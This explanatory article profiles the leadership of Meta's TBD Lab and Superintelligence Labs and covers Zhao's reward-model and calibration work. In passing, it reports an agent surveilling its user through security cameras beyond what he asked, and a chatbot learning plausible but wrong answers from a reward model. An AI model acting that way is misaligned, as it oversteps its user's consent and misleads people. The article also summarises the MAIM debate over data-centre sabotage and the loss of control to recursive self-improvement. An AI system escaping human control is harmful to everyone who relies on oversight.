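# Who leads Meta's TBD Lab: Alexandr Wang, Shengjia Zhao and the lines of authority around them

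## Alexandr Wang's appointment to run Meta's AI work, June 2025

TBD Lab (short for "to be determined") trains Meta's largest AI models. It is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which has held Meta's AI research, model, product and infrastructure teams since June 2025. Alexandr Wang runs TBD Lab and, as Meta's chief AI officer, also heads MSL. Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI, is MSL's chief scientist and sets its research agenda.

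The models are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and increasingly from images and video, and then generate text. A frontier model is one that is about as capable as the best models available when it is released. Superintelligence, the word in MSL's name, loosely means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the field has no agreed formal definition of the term.

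### Meta's AI work before Wang

In early 2025 Meta had two main groups of AI researchers. The older was FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), a long-term research laboratory that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded in 2013. FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun doubted that large language models would reach even human-level intelligence. The other group, a generative AI organisation, built Llama, a family of language models that Meta released for outsiders to use and modify. The Llama models of 2023 and 2024 did well.

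Critics complained of a rushed launch and a lack of openness when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, and suspected Meta of inflating the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Meta also seemed to be losing ground to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that likewise gives its models away. Meta kept postponing the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. Fortune's (2025) account of the June overhaul noted that Meta had not released a reasoning model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, though OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had. Researchers were leaving, and Meta had already reorganised its generative AI teams several times in two years.

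Wang cofounded Scale AI in 2016 to sell training data. AI models learn from examples, and for many purposes people have to prepare those examples by hand, for instance by marking what a picture shows or writing a good answer to a question. Scale hired contractors around the world to do this work and sold the results to AI developers, including Meta and OpenAI. It later helped businesses build their own AI applications, but data remained its largest source of revenue. Meta had invested in Scale's previous funding round, and the two companies had worked with the US Department of Defense on a military version of Llama 3.

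### From a phone call to the memo of 30 June

The story of how Wang got the job comes from Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told it on a podcast episode published on 12 October 2026 (Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*). Meta launched a new model, Muse Wonder, the same day, so both men had a reason to present the partnership as a success. *Fortune* had already reported one detail in June 2025, that the two began spending more time together that April.

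After Llama 4's poor reception, Zuckerberg started asking people outside Meta for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Zuckerberg recalled speaking with him for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

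Zuckerberg recalled two principles from the advice. One was that a laboratory does not need many people, because "talent density", the share of its staff who are exceptional, matters more than size. The other was a willingness to start from scratch. That suited Zuckerberg, who said on the podcast that he had been unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and was ready to rebuild the team. The drawback was that a small new group of outsiders would take over the most important work from the people already doing it.

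Wang told the podcaster David Senra that the deal with Scale took only five or six weeks from the first call, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. In June, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake (Shibu, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs, Names Who He Poached*), which values the whole company at about $29 billion. Wang and several other Scale employees moved to Meta as part of the deal. The money bought nearly half of an established business as well as Wang's move, and the published terms don't divide it between the two, though press reports often treat the whole sum as what Meta paid to get Wang.

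Goldman compared the deal to several others in which a large technology company took a start-up's leaders and know-how without buying the firm. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection this way, and Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character AI. Competition regulators find such deals harder to block because, on paper, no acquisition takes place.

On 30 June Zuckerberg sent Meta's staff an internal memo. *Fortune* obtained and printed the full text, so it is the best record of what Meta itself said about the appointment. Zuckerberg announced that the overall organisation would be called MSL and would include the teams behind Meta's existing models, the AI product teams, FAIR and "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models". He did not name the new lab, which is now known as TBD Lab.

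According to the memo, Wang had joined "to serve as our Chief AI Officer and lead MSL". Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and head AI products and applied research. *Fortune*'s summary called the two men co-leaders, but the memo gave only Wang a title and responsibility for the whole organisation. It did not specify whether Friedman would report to Wang.

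It also named eleven researchers and engineers who had joined from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, listing Zhao last and giving him no special role. Meta would continue work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which were to power its assistant, while the new lab began research on the next generation, aiming to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Zuckerberg described the lab as a "small talent-dense effort" and said he had spent months meeting people to assemble its founding group. Meta had adopted the first principle of Wang's memo, but only for the lab. By August 2025, Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and other staff across MSL, according to Fortune (2025).

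LeCun, who founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, kept his post as chief AI scientist, which Shibu distinguished from Wang's newly created one. But FAIR was now part of MSL, which Wang led, and according to later press reports, Wang was now LeCun's manager.

### The dispute over Wang's qualifications

Wang was 28 and had left MIT without a degree. He had run a company that supplied AI laboratories but had never run one himself. Goldman wrote on the day of the memo that Meta had put someone "who is not a computer scientist" in charge of all its AI efforts. She expected the choice to be unpopular with Meta's many scientists, a good number of whom had already left.

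LeCun made the same complaint more forcefully in a *Financial Times* interview that other outlets reported in January 2026. By then he had announced that he was leaving Meta to start his own company. He predicted that more staff would leave and called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). In the fuller quotation in Ngo (2026), *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, LeCun granted that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know", but said he had no experience of research or of how people practise it, and no sense of what would be "attractive or repulsive to a researcher".

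LeCun is not a neutral witness. He resented that the reorganisation had put a much younger man over him. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said in the same interview, as The Decoder reports. He also regards large language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence, so he would have opposed any chief AI officer whose task was to build better ones. Still, he had founded a leading industrial laboratory and knew what the work involves, and Wang does lack research experience, which nobody at Meta seems to have disputed.

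Zuckerberg did not dispute it either when he gave his reasons for the appointment. In the June memo he called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation", praised his sense of the historic importance of superintelligence, and noted that Scale had helped develop almost all the leading models. On the podcast he added that he had admired Wang for years and had needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories and join Meta. These are reasons to hire someone who can build an organisation and who has learned how many of Meta's competitors work by supplying them. They imply that research experience was not the main requirement.

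Zuckerberg wanted Wang to attract researchers, but LeCun thinks Wang does not know what attracts them. The eleven recruits named in the memo are weak evidence for Zuckerberg's view, because Meta was also offering extraordinary pay. Goldman reported packages of seven to nine figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, a claim that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called dishonest. Even with such pay on offer, some candidates chose OpenAI or Anthropic, according to one investor. Zuckerberg also did much of the recruiting himself. It is impossible to say how many of the eleven came because of Wang.

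The job also required technical judgement. Late in 2025 Zuckerberg was considering a commitment that he put offhand at $100 billion or $200 billion, before anyone had seen the models it was meant to support, and he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times to tell him that the model had to be good. LeCun's objection has most weight here, because a person who has never done research is poorly placed to judge alone whether a training effort is on course. But Wang had the help of the researchers Meta had just hired and, from July 2025, of Zhao as chief scientist.

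### Wang's views on superintelligence before Meta

In March 2025, while he still ran Scale, Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on national security, with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its central claim is that powerful states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, and would carry out the threat if necessary, to keep the rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance.

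The argument starts from the advantage a state would gain if it alone had superintelligence. With superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written later without Wang to defend the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise that the technology was for peaceful use.

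The paper argues that a lead of a few months could be enough for dominance because of an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, a small lead could become one that nobody can close. The process could also escape the control of the state that began it, so a rival has cause for alarm either way.

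Rivals are also able to act on their alarm. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. A state could therefore begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack data centres or their power supply. Since every leading state could do this to the others, each has reason not to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

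The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would survive to retaliate. Unlike retaliation under MAD, the response under MAIM comes first and is meant to stop the dangerous thing from existing. The paper does not assume that such a stand-off would be stable on its own, and recommends that states agree on steps of escalation, discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and set up ways to check one another's data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the first part of this as a forecast of how great powers will behave, whose claims readers can doubt one by one.

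Much of the criticism concerns the trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and both sides know in advance that it will bring a response, whereas AI capabilities rise gradually inside a rival's facilities, with no comparable moment to respond to. *Refining MAIM*, written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion by testing the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated line that triggers the response. Abecassis also argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react.

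Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does draw a line at the intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without humans. They say this would clearly justify disruption. They think most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold.

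The point about exactness is fair, but the example helps less than it seems to. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a recursion would run on a rival's own computers, and the rival would have every reason to hide it. The threat works only if other states can detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into striking early or by mistake. Their remedy is inspection and other verification, which they expect deterrence to pressure states into adopting in time, so MAIM is weakest before those measures exist.

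*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is partly sympathetic to *Superintelligence Strategy*. It counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, but doubts that it could do more than slow progress. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja share this worry and advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as escalation.

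### His views since joining Meta

In June 2025 Wang went from supplying the companies that were trying to build superintelligence to running such an effort himself. The official language around him also shifted its focus from rival states to individual users. He told Senra that he and Friedman had helped write Zuckerberg's memo on "personal superintelligence", whose guiding question was how powerful AI could make each person's life better.

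Wang wrote about the dangers of AI again on 22 November 2026, in an X post titled "Superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to an announcement by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, at Anthropic, of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Wang wrote that models were clearly going to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He saw the remaining obstacles as know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes a passage in which he found it equally hard to imagine control over a superintelligence a thousand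 times more capable than people in every field.

This is close to the fear in the March 2025 paper, which called recursive self-improvement "intelligence recursion" and gave loss of control as one of the two reasons for alarm about it. The paper relied on rival states being ready to disable a reckless project, whereas in the post and his replies to critics Wang relies on the people in charge of the laboratories. He called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is bound to come and that only its safety remains to be worked out, and he wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". As an example, he cited Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories, including Meta's, to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people rather than on AI that improves itself.

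Neither deterrence nor sabotage appears in the passages that Lichtenberg and Giella quote, or in the summary of the post in The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). This doesn't mean Wang has retracted the argument, and a senior executive of a company with some of the world's largest data centres has obvious reasons not to dwell on the case for attacking them. The closest Meta's recent statements come to the old argument is in an August 2026 essay by Zuckerberg, who wrote that the dangers of AI are best seen as a matter of finding "the right balance of power". He proposes to reach that balance by giving superintelligence to everyone.

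## Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist, July 2025

On 25 July 2025, less than a month after the memo that created MSL, Zuckerberg announced on Threads that Shengjia Zhao would be MSL's chief scientist. The appointment gave the organisation a senior leader with the research experience that Wang lacked. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the new lab and had been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta had decided to "formalize his leadership role" now that recruiting was going well (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Verdict also quoted Zuckerberg as writing that Zhao would set the lab's research agenda and scientific direction, "working directly with me and Alex".

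"From day one" is hard to reconcile with what Meta had said before. Meta signed Zhao and three other OpenAI researchers on 27 June, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Three days later, Zuckerberg's memo gave Zhao no special role. Wagner also wrote that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. Zhao may have been doing the job before it was announced, or Zuckerberg may have made the history sound neater than it was. The word "co-founded" is little help, since Meta's new lab has had several founders. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a Chinese report on the departure of Jiahui Yu, who was hired with Zhao, credits Yu with setting up TBD Lab with Zuckerberg and Wang.

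In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, offered a different explanation for the title. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) summarises the report: Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork, and Meta responded by making him chief scientist. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Zhao had been a co-founder and scientific leader from the start. As The Decoder noted, this does not contradict the report, because Zhao could have led the lab and still nearly left. The story is plausible, since two other recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, did return to OpenAI that summer after less than a month at Meta. But it rests on anonymous sources, who cannot show whether Zuckerberg would have given Zhao the title anyway.

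In a short post on Threads, Zhao said he looked forward to building artificial superintelligence and "aligning it to empower people", according to VentureBeat's *Meta announces its Superintelligence Labs Chief Scientist*. He did not say how he would align it, which means making it pursue the goals that people intend. The evidence that he was still at Meta a year later is indirect. In August 2026, 智东西 reported that Yu and Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, had left, but did not list Zhao among the departures.

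### Whom Zhao reports to

Press reports disagreed from the start about whom Zhao would report to. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps OpenAI Hire as Superintelligence Chief Scientist* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, states that Zhao "will report to Alexandr Wang". The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* says he reports to Zuckerberg and works with Wang. Zuckerberg did not name a manager in his post, and his phrase "working directly with me and Alex" is consistent with both accounts.

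Bloomberg's account is better supported, though neither outlet gave a source for its sentence about Zhao. Bloomberg's reporters did have a source inside or close to Meta, because the same story cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that LeCun would report to Wang. Their version also agrees with the June memo, which put Wang in charge of all of MSL. If MSL's chief scientist reported to someone else, Zuckerberg would probably have mentioned that exception when he described the job. The American Bazaar also placed Zhao under Wang, but it may have been following Bloomberg.

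The Decoder wrote in August that Wang leads the superintelligence organisation and that the organisation as a whole "reports directly to Mark Zuckerberg". Both can be true while Zhao reports to Wang. A writer who knew that the organisation reports to Zuckerberg, and read that Zhao would work directly with him, could easily have mistakenly concluded that Zuckerberg was Zhao's manager.

Zhao's formal reporting line to Wang may matter less than it would elsewhere. Zuckerberg put Zhao, not Wang, in charge of setting the research agenda and promised that Zhao would have direct access to him. If Wang and Zhao disagreed about how to train a model, Zhao could openly take the matter to Zuckerberg.

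### Two chief scientists

Meta now had two people whom the press called chief scientist. LeCun had spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as Meta's chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. After Zhao's appointment, LeCun stayed on as chief scientist of FAIR. The Decoder called Zhao "Chief AI Scientist", which was LeCun's title.

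Zhao's role was formally broader than LeCun's, because FAIR was part of MSL. But Zuckerberg described Zhao's job as setting the direction of "our new lab", and in the June memo "a new lab" had meant only what is now TBD Lab. If Zuckerberg meant the same thing in July, Zhao's authority was mainly over TBD Lab, and LeCun kept his own area of research. Nobody reported that LeCun answered to Zhao.

The overlap lasted less than six months. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that LeCun told colleagues in a memo on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company. The company would work on systems that "understand the physical world", remember and plan, according to Newsday, and Meta intended to be a partner.

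### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1

Zhao joined OpenAI in 2022. News reports called him a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a description that also fits many other people. OpenAI (2022) thanked more than eighty people when it launched ChatGPT, listing Zhao twelfth. His role in GPT-4, released in March 2023, is clearer, as he was the reward model lead.

A reward model is one of the main tools for turning a language model into a chatbot. The raw model has only learned to continue a text. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot learned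 from scores instead of copying examples. It produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The score's weakness is that it measures what people like. OpenAI conceded in the launch post that this stage had "no source of truth", so ChatGPT could learn to write answers that sounded right but were wrong. The trainers also preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and ChatGPT became wordy.

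A reasoning model goes through a further kind of reinforcement learning, aimed at its working as well as its answer. Before answering, the model writes out a series of steps called a chain of thought. On a competition mathematics problem, it may try a substitution, find a contradiction and start again another way. Training makes the habits that lead to good answers more common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first such model, o1, reports that the model learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon an approach that was failing. OpenAI did not publish how it scored the attempts, but a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests, so scoring in mathematics and coding need not depend on human judgment. *o1 a technical primer* explains that o1 searches through possible solutions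 within its chain of thought, so it does not need a separate search program.

This is probably what Zuckerberg meant when he wrote that Zhao had pioneered "a new scaling paradigm", though he did not explain the phrase. Scaling means making a model better by using more computing power. For years developers had done that mainly in the first stage of training, with larger models and more text. OpenAI found that o1's results also improved steadily when it used more computing power for reinforcement learning and when it gave the model more time to think about each question. OpenAI's charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power.

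On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question American mathematics exam for strong school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, and to 93% when a scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. People who compared answers without knowing which model had written them strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

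Zhao shares credit for this with fewer people than he does for ChatGPT. OpenAI named 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research, in alphabetical order, including Zhao and Hongyu Ren, whom Meta hired on the same day. It separately listed seven research leaders, and Zhao is not among them. "Pioneered" is therefore a fair word for a foundational contributor's role, if it isn't taken to mean that Zhao invented the method alone or ran the project. His experience was clearly attractive to Meta, which had no reasoning model when it hired him. MSL released its first, Muse Spark, in 2026.

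### Calibration research at Stanford

Before joining OpenAI, Zhao was a researcher at Stanford, where he studied, among other things, how far people can rely on a model's probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examines how useful calibration is to someone who has to act on a forecast, using the example of a hospital that buys a model to diagnose skin lesions from photographs.

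Suppose the hospital can treat a lesion or leave it alone. Treating a harmless lesion counts as a loss of 1 unit, leaving a malignant one untreated counts as a loss of 10, and the right choice counts as 0. Treatment then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of malignancy is above 1 in 11, about 9%. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance. The hospital treats none and expects 5 malignant cases, for a loss of 50. If the model is badly calibrated and 12 of the lesions are malignant, the actual loss is 120. Treating all 100 patients would have led to a loss of 88, one unit for each harmless lesion.

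Bad calibration caused the hospital to incur a larger loss than it expected and to choose the wrong action. Zhao and colleagues set out to rule out these failures with guarantees they called "accurate loss estimation" and "no regret", respectively.

Full calibration would provide both, but with more than two possible outcomes it requires far too much data. The model in their experiment chose among seven skin conditions. Even if it rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, it could issue 8,008 different forecasts. Checking each one on 100 patients would take about 800,000 patients, and that number grows rapidly as conditions are added. Most researchers had therefore settled for weaker tests, such as checking only the probability of the most likely diagnosis. Those tests protect only people whose decisions have a particular simple form.

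The way out was to notice that a hospital with two treatments does not need 8,008 separate guarantees. Only differences that could change a decision matter to it. Zhao and colleagues called a model decision-calibrated if the following holds for every set of costs, and every decision rule based on such costs, with a given number of actions:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

X is a patient's photograph, p̂(X) is the model's forecast, δ is the rule that turns the forecast into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action given the diagnosis. Ŷ is a diagnosis drawn from the model's forecast, and Y is the true diagnosis. The left side is the average loss the hospital expects, and the right side is the average loss it incurs.

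Such a decision rule divides all possible forecasts into a few regions with straight boundaries, one for each action. The equation holds for every set of costs if the average forecast in each region matches the average outcome, wherever the boundaries are drawn. To repair the forecasts, an algorithm looks for the division with the worst mismatch, shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error, and repeats until no large mismatch is left. In the example, it would raise the 5% forecasts to 12%. The hospital would then treat all 100 patients, and its expected and actual costs would both be 88. Zhao and colleagues proved that the repair does not make the forecasts less accurate overall. They also proved that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration needs exponentially more.

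They tested it on a public collection of skin-lesion images, using a model that was about 90% accurate and 500 randomly generated sets of losses for three possible actions. About five rounds of correction narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses more than Dirichlet calibration, an established method, did. The decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories, the method still helped where Dirichlet calibration failed, but the gains were smaller and the corrections were more likely to fit quirks of the data.

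The guarantee covers averages over many patients, and Zhao and colleagues warned that a hospital cannot promise it to any individual patient. The worst division is also hard to compute. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* replaces the sharp boundaries with smooth ones to make the search manageable, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) identifies this search as a technical requirement of the approach.

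Calibration came up again in Zhao's work at OpenAI. After its first stage of training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions. Later training, which included reinforcement learning with the reward model, made its calibration significantly worse.

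## The August 2025 reorganisation and Nat Friedman's product role

When Zhao became chief scientist in July 2025, MSL was still largely made up of teams that Meta had built before Wang arrived. They included FAIR, AGI Foundations and a group for AI products. Meta had formed AGI Foundations that May to continue developing Llama. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human.) In August, Wang emailed staff a plan that broke up AGI Foundations and organised MSL into four groups.

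| Group | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | The computing infrastructure for all of this |

These names come from Bloomberg's report on the email. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence* and Chang and Wang's *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* both relay that report. Business Insider published the email's text. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Meta did not respond when *Fortune* asked it to confirm the contents.

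The accounts agree on the four groups but differ on some names. Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, lists LeCun with Fergus at FAIR and Amir Frenkel with Ramani at MSL Infra. LeCun was FAIR's chief scientist, so the first difference is small. Frenkel had co-led AGI Foundations, and Bloomberg reported that both of its leaders were moving to "strategic MSL initiatives" under Wang, which sounds like a different job from running the infrastructure.

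Wang also changed how the groups would work together. FAIR, which had operated much like a university department, was to become an "innovation engine" whose research would go straight into TBD Lab's training runs. The staff of AGI Foundations went to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and Glover noticed that Wang did not mention TBD Lab as a destination for any of them. The Information expected the lab's leads to be new hires such as Jack Rae, Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu and Hongyu Ren, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. So the people who had made Llama 4 were mostly kept away from its successor. Meta froze hiring in MSL at about the same time, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that anyone joining from outside or from another part of Meta needed Wang's personal approval.

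The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. Wang conceded in the email that reorganisations are disruptive, but wrote that this one would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term".

### Where Zhao fits

In Bloomberg's account, Zhao does not head any of the four groups. Goldman, however, wrote that Zhao was one of four group leaders who would report to Wang, and that Zhao would lead "the research team" as chief scientist.

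The two accounts conflict. If Wang ran TBD Lab himself, only three group heads were left to report to him. And if "the research team" meant FAIR, its head was Fergus, who had returned to Meta from Google DeepMind that spring. Goldman may have taken the title of chief scientist to mean that Zhao managed a research group, or may have been thinking of the researchers inside TBD Lab. Bloomberg's account is more specific because it names each group and its head.

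Glover notes that Zhao was the only senior figure whom Wang did not mention as reporting to him. That could support The Decoder's claim in July that Zhao answered to Zuckerberg. But Wang was writing about what would change, and Zhao's appointment was less than a month old, so there may have been nothing new to announce. The simplest reading is that Zhao had no group of his own and set the scientific direction for work that other people managed, especially in TBD Lab. SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary of a May 2026 podcast interview with Wang, describes the same arrangement, with Zhao setting the scientific agenda and TBD Lab as the core research group.

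According to 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, a Chinese account of Wang's October 2026 interview with Senra, Wang said he had more than 200 direct reports, including nearly all of TBD Lab's researchers. On paper, then, nearly all the people who train the models report directly to Wang, not through Zhao.

Wang probably could not direct their work in detail, since a half-hour meeting with each of 200 people once a month would take 100 hours. He said he doesn't try to, because researchers of this quality need a good environment more than they need a manager, and he compared his role to a coach's. At Scale, he had held strong opinions about every small thing. If his account is accurate, the researchers and Zhao must make most of the scientific decisions in TBD Lab, even though Wang formally manages nearly all of them.

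### Friedman's move from partner to subordinate

In June 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Friedman would "partner" with Wang to lead MSL. By late August, Goldman and Glover both described Friedman as reporting to Wang, and Glover remarked on the contrast with how Friedman's role was first presented.

The August reorganisation may have been less of a demotion for Friedman than it looks, since the June memo had already put Wang in charge of all of MSL. Friedman's field was AI products and applied research in both months. The reorganisation added a group with that name and a manager above him.

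Although Friedman ran a different group, he worked in the same room as the people training the models. In September 2025 a reporter walked through TBD Lab's area, which sits next to Zuckerberg's desk and requires a special badge, and saw Wang, Friedman and Daniel Gross there among a couple of dozen researchers (Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*).

Friedman's group took over turning models and research into features of Meta's consumer products. Connor Hayes, who had led the earlier AI products group, had already moved to run Threads, Meta's rival to X. How much Friedman's job mattered depended on what Meta wanted superintelligence for. Goldman argued that the whole effort was best understood as an extension of Meta's "product machine", since advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp brings in nearly all of the company's revenue. On that view, Wang's models would start to earn back their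 cost through the products Friedman's group worked on. Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, disagreed and told Goldman that Meta was simply trying to build the most powerful models it could.

Gross's role is less certain. He had run the start-up Safe Superintelligence and was Friedman's partner in a venture capital firm. Two people with knowledge of the plans told the *New York Times* that he and Friedman would lead the development of new AI features together, according to Capital Brief. Bloomberg's account of the email has Friedman alone in charge of the group. Gross could have shared the work without sharing the title, and he had moved on to something else by the following spring.

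### The job cuts of October 2025

A person familiar with the August plan told Bloomberg that it involved no layoffs. The *New York Times* reported at the same time that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division, which had grown to several thousand people, by cutting jobs or moving staff elsewhere.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, all of them in the three groups other than TBD Lab. Meta was now pursuing talent density in the rest of MSL too, through layoffs instead of selective hiring. Chang and Wang had reported in August that longtime employees resented the newcomers' nine-figure pay packages, and the October cuts protected the group where those newcomers worked.

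### Who runs Muse

Friedman still held the product role in autumn 2026. On 8 September, Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Two weeks after the launch, users noticed that Muse closely resembled OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, and Friedman replied for Meta. TechCrunch's report of the exchange identified him as head of product for MSL, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026) and a Ukrainian version, Сизов's *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю* (2026).

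Friedman's post covers only MSL, though his title is easy to confuse with Naomi Gleit's. Gleit is Head of Product for Meta as a whole and leads its Central Products group (Meta's *Naomi Gleit*).

Friedman wrote that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it as a product. Users had found that the two agents shared file names, including SOUL.md, a plain text file that sets out an agent's personality, tone and limits. Friedman did not deny it, and said Steinberger had got those things exactly right. He also said that he had started using OpenClaw in January 2026 and then bought several hundred Mac minis so that MSL staff could try it, according to 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, a Chinese report. His answers suggest that he made the design decisions, or at least approved them.

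Wang told Senra much the same story. He thought Friedman was the first person in MSL to use OpenClaw seriously, and described Friedman's reaction as somewhere between terror and ecstasy. Friedman had told his agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it began watching him through security cameras and praising him when he drank. Wang tried OpenClaw on Friedman's advice. In February 2026 both men wrote memos on personal agents for Meta's board, and within a week or two a team had a prototype to show the directors, though it crashed constantly. Fewer than 200 people turned it into a product in seven months.

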